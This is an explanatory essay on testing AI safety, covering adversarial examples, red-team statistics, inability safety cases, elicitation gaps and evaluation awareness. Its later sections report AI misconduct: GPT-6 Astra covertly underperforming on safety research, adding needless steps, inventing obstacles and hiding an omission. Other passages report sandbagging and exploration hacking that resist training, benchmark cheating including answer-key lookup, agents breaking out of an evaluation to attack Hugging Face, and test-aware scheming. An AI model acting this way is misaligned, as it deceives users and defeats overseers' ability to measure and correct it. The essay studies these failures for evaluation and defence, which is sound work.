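In 2013 researchers showed that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a photograph so slightly that people saw no difference. The altered photograph is an adversarial example. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define it by two conditions, which come to this:

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and c(x′) ≠ c*(x)

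Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, D measures the distance between them, and ε is the largest change allowed. The classifier's answer, c(x′), must differ from the true label, c*(x). Under one common bound, each brightness value in the image can change by up to 8 steps out of 256.

A high score on ordinary images is no evidence against this weakness. The expected error that benchmarks estimate, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], is an average over images as they come. The error under attack is an average over the worst version of each image within the bound:

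E[ max ℓ(f(X + δ), Y) ], taking the maximum over all changes δ no larger than ε

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that attackers can often reduce a classifier's accuracy from better than human to the level of random guessing.

Nobody can check every possible change to an image, so testers search for harmful ones and count the images for which they succeed. The search can miss harmful changes, so the error they measure can be lower than the true error under attack on those images, but never higher. A careless search makes a system look more robust than it is.

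### Defences that passed weak tests

Attackers usually search by following the gradient, a calculation of which small changes to the pixels would raise the classifier's error fastest. By 2018 researchers were publishing defences that seemed to withstand this search. Athalye and colleagues examined nine such defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Each defence's developers had argued that it would hold even against an attacker with full access to the network.

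Seven of the nine relied on an effect that Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless for guiding the search, but the adversarial examples still existed. After adjusting the search, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, while staying within the bounds the developers had set. Four of the techniques, used on their own, left the classifier with 0% accuracy. One of the two defences that did not rely on this effect was adversarial training, in which developers train the network on adversarial examples. It kept 47% accuracy under attack.

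Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of the effect and cautioned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that the list was not conclusive.

A better response was to design an attack for each defence. Almost no developers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. That year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all thirteen of the recent defences they took from the main conferences (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). They reduced most of them to the accuracy of a baseline model and needed no new tools. The developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own.

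Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result does not estimate how many defences fail in general. But it shows that experts who try to test a system properly can miss flaws that other experts find with familiar methods. The developers were also testing their own work, and finding no flaws made for a better paper. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show there is no way in, because an attacker needs only one.

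### Proof within a bound

Certified robustness avoids the search altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee for a method that classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and gives the most common answer. A small change to the image can shift this vote only so far. If one label wins a share p of the votes, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

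r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 84% of the noisy copies come out as "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1 and r is about 0.5, and an attacker who stays within that distance can't change the answer, however clever the attack. (Testers estimate p from a sample of copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which they set in advance.)

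On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a distance of 0.5. This means that for 49% of the test images, their classifier was right and no change smaller than 0.5 could have made it wrong. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 0.5 shifts each colour value by only about a third of one brightness step out of 255. The certificate does not cover larger changes, such as rotating the picture. Certification also takes a lot of computation, because each answer requires many runs of the network. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this the main weakness of what was then the strongest certification method.

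For language models, nobody knows what bound to set. An image classifier should still recognise a cat after a tiny change to the photograph, but a language model should refuse to help build a weapon however someone words the request. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that any text might be an attack and that "harmful" has no formal definition. They see little hope of principled defences under these conditions, and add that even defending image classifiers against small changes remains largely unsolved. Developers of language models therefore have to rely on searches for failures, and need a way to judge how much evidence a search provides.

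### When survival counts as evidence

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientific theories earn their standing by surviving severe attempts to refute them. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2006) objects that Popper restricted himself to deductive logic, so he had no way to show that a given test was severe. Her *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) uses probability to define severity. A claim has passed a severe test to the extent that the test would probably have found flaws in the claim if there were any. She calls a result "bad evidence, no test" if the method was practically guaranteed to agree with the claim.

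Her example is a model from Duke University meant to predict which chemotherapy would suit a patient. More than 100 people signed up for clinical trials that used it between 2007 and 2010. Its developers had checked it on held-back samples, as they should, but a whistleblower reported that they had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When outside researchers repeated the check without mixing training and test data, the predictions were no better than chance. The model could hardly have failed the original check, so passing it was no evidence that the model worked.

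In Toulmin's terms, the datum is that testers searched for a flaw and found none, the claim is that the system has no such flaw, and the warrant is that such a search would generally have found it. Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, calls the probability that a test would have exposed a flaw its "severity". This probability determines how much a clean result should reassure anyone.

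Suppose that half of all systems of some kind have a serious flaw, and that a search finds such flaws 90% of the time. Out of 200 systems, 100 have the flaw and the search misses it in 10 of them. The 100 sound systems also come out clean. So 10 of the 110 clean results, or 9%, hide a flaw. If the search finds flaws only 30% of the time, it misses 70, and 70 of the 170 clean results, or 41%, hide one. In general, with s for the severity of the search,

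P(flaw | clean) = P(flaw)(1 − s) / [P(flaw)(1 − s) + 1 − P(flaw)]

The starting estimate also matters. Someone who has seen attackers break thirteen defences out of thirteen might start with a 90% chance of a flaw instead of 50%, and then a 47% chance remains even after the better search finds nothing. Mayo keeps such estimates out of severity because how well people have tested a claim is a different question from how probable it is, but someone deciding whether to release a system needs to answer both.

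Repeating a weak search can make up for its weakness. Seven searches that each find flaws 30% of the time would together leave just under 8%, slightly better than the single strong search. But this holds only if the searches miss flaws independently, and seven teams that know the same tricks will tend to miss the same ones.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) adapts this arithmetic to AI models, where a determined tester may get something objectionable out of even an acceptable model. The strength of a clean result therefore depends on both how often the search succeeds against unsafe models and how often it succeeds against acceptable ones. If these rates are 90% and 10%, a clean result lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 10%. If they are 90% and 85%, the probability falls only to 40%. Readers can't tell these cases apart when developers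 publish only how often an attack succeeds.

A search that reliably distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones can provide strong evidence. Kaur calculates that if a campaign finds failures in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one clean campaign is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list, assuming unsafe models fail one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones one in 2,000. But a campaign counts as only one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply. To learn how often the search finds failures in unsafe models, testers have to try it on a model they know to be unsafe. Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish this rate, without which nobody can weigh a clean result.

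### Red teams and the price of a failure

The American military used the term "red team" in the 1960s when it modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. AI developers borrowed the term for people, and later programs, that try to make a language model misbehave. In 2022 Anthropic published 38,961 attacks that crowd workers had made on its models, and DeepMind used language models to attack another language model.

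*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed these and four other exercises and found that crowd workers with limited time kept returning to subjects on which the model failed easily. Subjects that took more effort may have gone completely untested, so the first number may make the test sound more severe than it was. Automated attacks had a different gap, because the programs that scored the replies had learned to recognise only certain kinds of offensive language.

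Later testers measured effort instead of counting attempts. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) try to get past a model's safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, with a universal jailbreak, a method that works for a wide range of harmful requests. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they had found one in every system they had tested, but it was taking them longer. For requests about biological misuse, it took 10 minutes of expert time on one leading system and more than 7 hours on another released six months later.

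That comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the institute's Xander Davies, gives figures for a single model of about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness, and UK AISI attributes the rest mostly to how much work developers put into their defences.

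Since these searches always succeeded, developers could not argue that attackers had found no failure. They could still argue that most attackers would give up before succeeding. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how to turn this argument into an estimate of risk, which is the difference between the harm expected with the AI assistant and the harm expected without it. To estimate the harm with the assistant, the developer combines the time testers needed to get past the safeguards with a guess at how long would-be attackers will keep trying. Suppose 100 people a year want a model's help with an attack, and 60 of them would persist for ten minutes but only 3 for seven hours. Safeguards that take seven hours to defeat instead of ten minutes would then cut the number who get through from 60 to 3.

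The guess about how persistent attackers will be is hard to check, and the time they need can drop suddenly. The first of UK AISI's two systems took 10 minutes to break because the weakness was already public.

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the dollar cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models under the same conditions.

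| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields together, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

FAR.AI states that the result for the top two models does not certify that they are safe. Its tools combined known kinds of attack to simulate a low-effort attacker, and experts found about ten times as many ways to break some models. UK AISI had announced in February 2026 that its automated technique could produce universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. A cost of $14,000 would deter a casual attacker but not a government. The comparison between models is more reliable than the dollar figures because all four faced the same attacks.

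### Agents that search for failures

Models that work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, can cause harm even when nobody is attacking them. They might meet too many situations for people to test by hand, so developers have begun to automate the search for failures. *CART* (2026) describes a system that uses the result of each test to choose the next. On every model with a baseline for comparison, the system found more failures than a fixed list of prompts did, and the difference was largest for agents. Its developers caution that their results do not estimate failure rates in real use.

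In December 2026 OpenAI described its auditor agents, which use a large amount of computing power to look for ways another model might misbehave. An auditor can change the task and the surroundings, then adapt its next attempt to what the model does. OpenAI uses auditors to look for failures that are too rare to appear in everyday use, that existing tests miss, or that would do too much damage if they first appeared after release. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a restricted environment to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests for later models and plans to make auditing a core source of evidence in its safety cases.

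These findings show that the failures can happen. An audit that found none would be harder to interpret, because OpenAI has not said how often its auditors catch a flaw that is known to be there. Automated auditors could make that rate easier to measure, because a company can run the same auditor from scratch on a deliberately flawed model as many times as it can afford. Human red teaming takes so much work that testers usually try each scenario only once, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate attacks tailored to a particular defence, but agents that revise their own attempts may be changing that. However, repeated audits by similar agents may share a blind spot, and a model that recognises an audit may behave better during it than in use.

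### When to stop searching

Many red-team exercises end when the time or money runs out, so a clean result may reflect the size of the budget. Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on what a red team should look for, who should be on it, what counts as success or what to publish afterwards. The organisers of only three of the six exercises they reviewed had released examples of the harmful behaviour they found. They argue that offering red teaming as the answer to every safety worry comes close to "security theater". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) repeated the complaint about missing standards a year later.

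Even the numbers that developers publish are hard to use. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often do not support the comparisons people draw from them. For instance, an attack that works on 1% of tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, so one team could report 1% and another 63% for the same weakness. The rate also depends on how success is judged. Rando and colleagues note that many automatic judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless.

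Several groups have tried to fill this gap. Feffer and colleagues listed questions for red teams to answer, such as whether their resources match those of a real adversary. FAR.AI published a minimum standard, a set of known attacks that any leading model should withstand because some developers already defend against them. Failing shows that a model's developer left out an available defence, but a model that passes may still be insecure. UK AISI released a tool that stops a test once its estimates are precise enough. This saves computing time when testers already know what they are measuring, but it can't show whether they have overlooked a whole kind of failure.

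Kaur's arithmetic comes closest to a rule for when to stop searching. The developer decides how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay an acceptable one. If it would be a hundred times worse, and the odds that the model is unsafe start out even, testing has to bring those odds down to 1 to 100 or lower. If a campaign would find a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, each campaign that finds none divides the odds by nine. Two such campaigns leave the odds at 1 to 81 and three at 1 to 729, so the developer can stop after three, provided that each one started from scratch and shared nothing with the others.

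The rule is only as reliable as the two rates. Testers measure the first rate on models with planted flaws, and they can only plant the kinds of flaw people have already thought of. The developers whose thirteen defences were broken might well have passed such a check, since many had tested against the attacks that broke earlier defences.

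## How can anyone show that a model is unable to do harm?

Experts who try to get past a language model's safeguards usually succeed eventually. If the model lacks the skill to help cause a disaster, their success does little damage, because bypassing the safeguards doesn't give the model new knowledge. Around 2023, developers began testing their most advanced models for dangerous abilities before release, hoping to find none.

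### From a threat to a decision

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued for testing separately whether a model is able to cause extreme harm and whether it tends to. By extreme they meant on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They expected tendency to be harder to test than ability, because good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. The nine dangerous abilities they list include breaking into computer systems, manipulating people and helping to build weapons. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful goals of its own.

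A test of dangerous ability starts from a threat model, which is an account of who might cause what harm and how. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a person without technical expertise who wants to find and exploit flaws in the computers that run critical national infrastructure. Testers use proxy tasks to stand in for a real attack. Here they are capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a practice system. The testers then set a threshold by estimating how well a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level up, would do without the model. If the model can't raise the non-expert to that level, it passes. If it can, the developer has to decide what to do. Shevlane and colleagues discuss options that include restricting access, withholding the model and pausing training.

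Tests of dangerous ability reverse the incentive that developers had with benchmarks. A developer who wants a high benchmark score will look hard for the prompts, tools and settings that produce it. On these tests, a low score benefits the developer, who therefore has no commercial reason to look for a clumsy prompt or broken tool that may have lowered it. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks the model does badly. Shevlane and colleagues compare training a model to pass such tests with the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company rigged its cars to hide their emissions from inspectors.

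### The argument written out

Companies in industries such as nuclear energy and aviation write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the practice to advanced AI. The simplest argument they describe, the inability argument, is that a model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a version in which the developer draws several red lines and gives evidence that the model crosses none of them. The paper does not claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-term systems.

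The argument has four premises:

1. Causing the harm requires some ability, X.
2. A model with X would succeed at the proxy tasks.
3. The testers drew out the most the model can do, and it still fell below the threshold.
4. It fell far enough below that later improvements will not carry it over.

For the first premise, testers have to be about as good as real attackers at thinking of ways a model could contribute to harm. Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest attacks, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But testers can list only attacks that resemble known ones. For new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues would have the developer watch for trouble after release and take the model offline if it appears. They point out that the harm might spread faster than anyone could respond, that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw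 a product, and that nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. So this safety case, though meant to rest on what the model can't do, also depends partly on how well the developer can respond.

The second premise faces the reverse of the construct validity problem with benchmarks, because a model might have the ability and still fail the test. UK AISI found that models' performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of a low score in the others. Testers can check their proxy tasks with an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. These studies are slow and expensive, and the volunteers may not try as hard as a real attacker would.

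The third premise, about elicitation (drawing out the most a model can do), is the hardest to establish. The fourth partly makes up for this, because small errors in elicitation won't matter if a model fails even much easier versions of the dangerous task. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model so limited that almost any test would have cleared it.

### The elicitation gap

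A test score shows that a model can do at least that well, but an inability argument needs to show that it can do no better than some limit. Let s be the measured score, c the best score anyone could get from the model, and T the threshold. The argument works only if

T − s > c − s

Testers can calculate the left side, the safety margin, but can only estimate the right side, the elicitation gap, because nobody knows c.

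In an invented example, a developer has 100 tasks that involve finding flaws in software and has set the threshold at 50. Its testers try one method after another.

| What the testers do | Tasks solved | Margin below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model in plain words | 18 | 32 |
| Improve the wording of the request | 24 | 26 |
| Also let the model run and debug code | 37 | 13 |
| Also train it on 200 solved examples | 56 | None |

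If the testers had stopped after a day, they would have reported a comfortable margin of 32 points, but the gap was at least 38 points. The model was the same in the first three rows, and only the testers' effort changed. Even 56 may not be the limit, since someone with better examples might get 70.

The 200 examples in the last row might have taught the model something new instead of revealing what it could already do. Whether this matters depends on who will have access. An attacker who can download the weights can do the same training, so the relevant score is 56. For a model that people can use only through a company's website, 37 may be more accurate. To avoid overestimating ability, UK AISI tunes its methods on different tasks from those it uses for the final score.

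Elicitation gaps can stay hidden for a long time. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out a chain of thought significantly improved its performance. Anyone who had measured its limits before then would have underestimated them. Goemans and colleagues recommend that testers keep refining their prompts, tools and training until further work brings little improvement. They concede that a government might have a secret collection of software flaws to train on, which no tester could match, and recommend setting thresholds low to allow for this. In an early account of its methods, UK AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have come close to the limit of a model's abilities.

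### When the margin is gone

Clymer and colleagues rate the inability argument as potentially strong but score it "weak" on scalability, meaning how well it would apply to very powerful systems. They reason that a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too, because the same skills serve both purposes. For example, a model that can find and repair flaws in software has much of the skill needed to exploit them. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) also expects future systems to become too capable for developers to argue from inability. Developers would then have to argue that safeguards contain the model, or that it reliably behaves as intended.

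When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, for any model with that ability. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had it, but applied the safeguards anyway. They included filters against requests for help with such weapons and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic still argued from inability that Opus 4 did not need the next set of safeguards, ASL-4.

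By November 2026, OpenAI was releasing models that it acknowledged had crossed its thresholds. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of OpenAI's two levels. It also meets the High threshold for biological and chemical threats and for AI self-improvement, and was OpenAI's first publicly released model to do so for self-improvement. In cybersecurity, the case for releasing it therefore depends on safeguards and on the model's behaviour. In biology, OpenAI can still argue that the model lacks dangerous ability, but only at the Critical level. Scores had fallen slightly on the High-level biology tests and risen slightly on the Critical-level ones. Mowshowitz doubts that the model is Critical in biology but isn't confident, partly because he worries that it may be underperforming. A small drop in a newer model's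 score could also be noise or a real loss of ability, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

UK AISI's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, illustrate the shift from ability to behaviour. They measured whether Astra would go beyond an authorised cybersecurity task and attack outsiders. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which involves planting malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did this much less often when the testers stated that anything not listed was out of bounds. Because a clearer instruction can't remove a skill, this was an improvement in behaviour. Attacking the simulation may have been easier than attacking real systems, and the tests were not designed to find the most that Astra could do.

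### Models made to hide their abilities

So far the gap between measured and real ability has been the testers' fault, but it can also come from sandbagging, when a model underperforms on a test, either on purpose or because someone trained it to. Anthropic distinguishes this from innocent underperformance, such as when a model refuses a question because of its safety training or misunderstands what the tester wants. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues still called sandbagging hypothetical and thought the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of such deception.

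*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2025, first posted in 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could, when prompted, do badly on tests of dangerous ability while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. The researchers also used password-locking, which trains a model to perform well only if the prompt contains a password. Some models learned to hit a chosen score. Attempts to make a locked model give the same answers as a weaker one had only "mediocre success".

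A tester who doesn't have the password needs another way to recover the hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) locked models on programming, mathematics and other tasks so that they imitated a much weaker model, then tried to unlock them with further training. A single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem often restored performance on others, even some locked with different passwords. Poor demonstrations recovered less of the ability, however many the researchers used.

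In those experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could find such models without knowing this in advance. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they underperformed on certain tests unless given a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. A second team had 160 working hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal signals. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right, still slightly worse than guessing. The most effective way to hide sandbagging was to train a model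 on the actual outputs of a weaker one, the method that had worked only moderately well a year earlier.

Another result from the game was more encouraging for anyone making an inability argument: training on one correct answer to a question from the test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. Training on other tests did not work. The method sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof, and Taylor and colleagues recommend routinely training models this way before measuring their abilities. They also caution that a model locked by a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

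### Training that a model can resist

Testers can easily supply correct answers to school mathematics problems, but they may have no good demonstrations of abilities beyond those of human experts. Greenblatt and colleagues identify this as the case where their method may be unreliable. The usual substitute is reinforcement learning, which only requires testers to recognise success in the model's own attempts. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the hidden ability in their experiments, but the models they tested had only learned to imitate weaker ones.

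Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, trained reasoning models to follow deliberate strategies for underperforming. The method exploits a weakness in how reinforcement learning works. In one common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and training adjusts it according to how much better or worse than average each attempt was:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the average for the group, and σ is the spread of the rewards. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its A is large and positive, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did. If the model avoids the right approach every time, all eight attempts earn the same reward, every difference from the average is zero, and training has no better attempt to reinforce. A tester would see no improvement in the reward and might conclude that the model can't learn the task.

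Jang and colleagues' models resisted reinforcement learning in this way on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. Another method of elicitation, training on harmless worked examples, quickly restored the hidden ability. Programs that monitored the models' reasoning or actions could detect the behaviour, as could adding random noise to the weights. The researchers had built the behaviour in, so their experiments do not show that any model has resisted training on its own initiative. But they also found that leading models can reason explicitly about holding back when they have enough information about their training. The models did this more often when they came across the information while working than when the instructions supplied it.

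Good demonstrations are the more dependable way to expose a hidden ability, but they become scarce as models become more capable than the people who would write them. Tests of the most advanced models therefore have to rely more on the substitute method, which a model can be trained to resist.

### GPT-6 Astra and safety research

In these studies, researchers had told or trained the models to underperform. In 2025 Anthropic was not yet worried about sabotage by existing models, because people would notice the sandbagging it had observed. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on safety research without being asked to and without telling its users.

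OpenAI's own researchers were the first to notice that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They spotted this on 20 August, two weeks before its release, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. One project, on measuring sabotage by models, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

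To test whether a model's performance depends on the apparent purpose of the work, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Graders used a checklist that Astra couldn't see. Astra completed about 10% of the checklist items when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

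Open refusals explained little of the gap, as OpenAI found by removing different groups of runs:

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the loss therefore came from runs in which Astra's chain of thought contained some ethical doubt but no decision to hold back, which is also why OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This association doesn't prove that the doubt caused the poor work, since the tasks that prompted doubt may have differed in other ways. But another result also suggests that it did. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes Marcus Williams of OpenAI as saying that an instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50%.

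When employees used Astra day to day, its chain of thought included a decision to silently withhold help in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. OpenAI says the true rates may be higher, because in the experiment Astra could underperform without any such decision appearing in its chain of thought. In one case, Astra left a grading model's reasoning out of data a researcher had requested and decided not to mention the omission.

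OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research, but it could not rule out motives that did not appear in the chain of thought. OpenAI's simplest explanation is that Astra was too cautious, because much safety research looks harmful on the surface. Such research can involve training models to evade monitors or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Neel Nanda, a researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, replied that an aligned model would simply say it didn't want to help.

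The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the automatic graders used in that training had given higher scores for quietly doing less than for refusing or finishing the job. OpenAI could not establish that this grader was the cause. Subtracting the changes that one set of training examples had made to Astra's weights closed the gap, but further experiments did not show that those examples alone explained it.

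For an inability argument, why Astra does less matters less than the size of the drop. A model that does about 40% less when a task looks ethically doubtful may also do less on a test of dangerous ability, because the tasks in such a test look doubtful by design. Its score would then be too low even without any intent to deceive. One check, suggested by OpenAI's paired tasks, is to give the model the same problem in a harmless disguise and compare the scores. This is feasible for computer code, where a tester can rename everything without changing what the program does, but much harder for a question about how to grow a dangerous virus.

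## Do AI systems behave differently when they are tested?

GPT-6 Astra did less when a task looked like safety research. Tests often have recognisable features too, such as an invented company or a conveniently placed temptation. A model that recognises a test can spoil it in two ways. It can score well without having the ability being tested, for example by finding the answers. It can also behave differently because it suspects a test, so its behaviour there doesn't match its behaviour in ordinary use. Testers can catch cheating by checking how the model reached its answers. To detect a change in behaviour, they need to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

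### High scores without the ability

BrowseComp is a benchmark that tests web research with very specific questions, each combining several conditions. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident on this benchmark that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions looked more like a benchmark than a user's request, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the model bypassed the test using the reasoning ability the test was meant to measure. The score was therefore evidence of some skill, but of little use to someone whose research question has no answer key.

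Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured how much cheating can inflate scores. The study, from the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 records individually. Under the basic instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. The share they solved without cheating was therefore

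41.5% × (1 − 0.371) = 26.1%

All but one of the models cheated, and some scores were up to five times too high. Unlike most benchmark faults, cheating that varies between models can change their ranking.

Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating overall but did not stop it. Under the strictest instructions, which threatened automatic failure, their tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and for four the instructions made cheating more common. Earlier audits had found much less cheating. The American standards agency NIST, for instance, found it in 0.3% of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark, but that is a share of all logs rather than of passes, so the figures are not directly comparable.

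UK AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating tried to cheat. Asking the models did not reliably reveal these attempts, and their chains of thought often contained no mention of them, so testers need another way to detect them.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went outside the cybersecurity evaluation they were taking and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

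Accounts of the motive differ. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an essay critical of the company, describes the break-in as an attempt to get a cheat sheet. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers. METR's account is better evidence because it comes from an investigation of the agents' behaviour and reasoning, though it is still tentative about the motive. The difference matters because an agent with the answers can skip the work, while an agent that knows how the grader works can adjust its behaviour to score well.

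### Fewer covert actions, more awareness of tests

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use the evaluation differential:

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is how often the model shows some behaviour in test-like conditions, and P_D is how often it does so in conditions like deployment. A test score alone gives only P_T. In the paper's example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases and would scheme in 25% of real ones. ED, which is P_T minus P_D, is then −20 percentage points, and the test makes the model look much safer than it is.

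A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave reason to expect differences in this direction. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. As a proxy, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task. They trained the models o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of principles before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception.

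They then tested the models in more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built independently so that they would not resemble the training. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' reasoning also mentioned tests more often after the training, so either greater honesty or a better ability to spot tests could explain the fall.

To find out whether awareness of being tested mattered, the researchers edited the chains of thought. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and rarer when they added it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the awareness themselves, but it doesn't show how much of the fall from 13% to 0.4% came from awareness.

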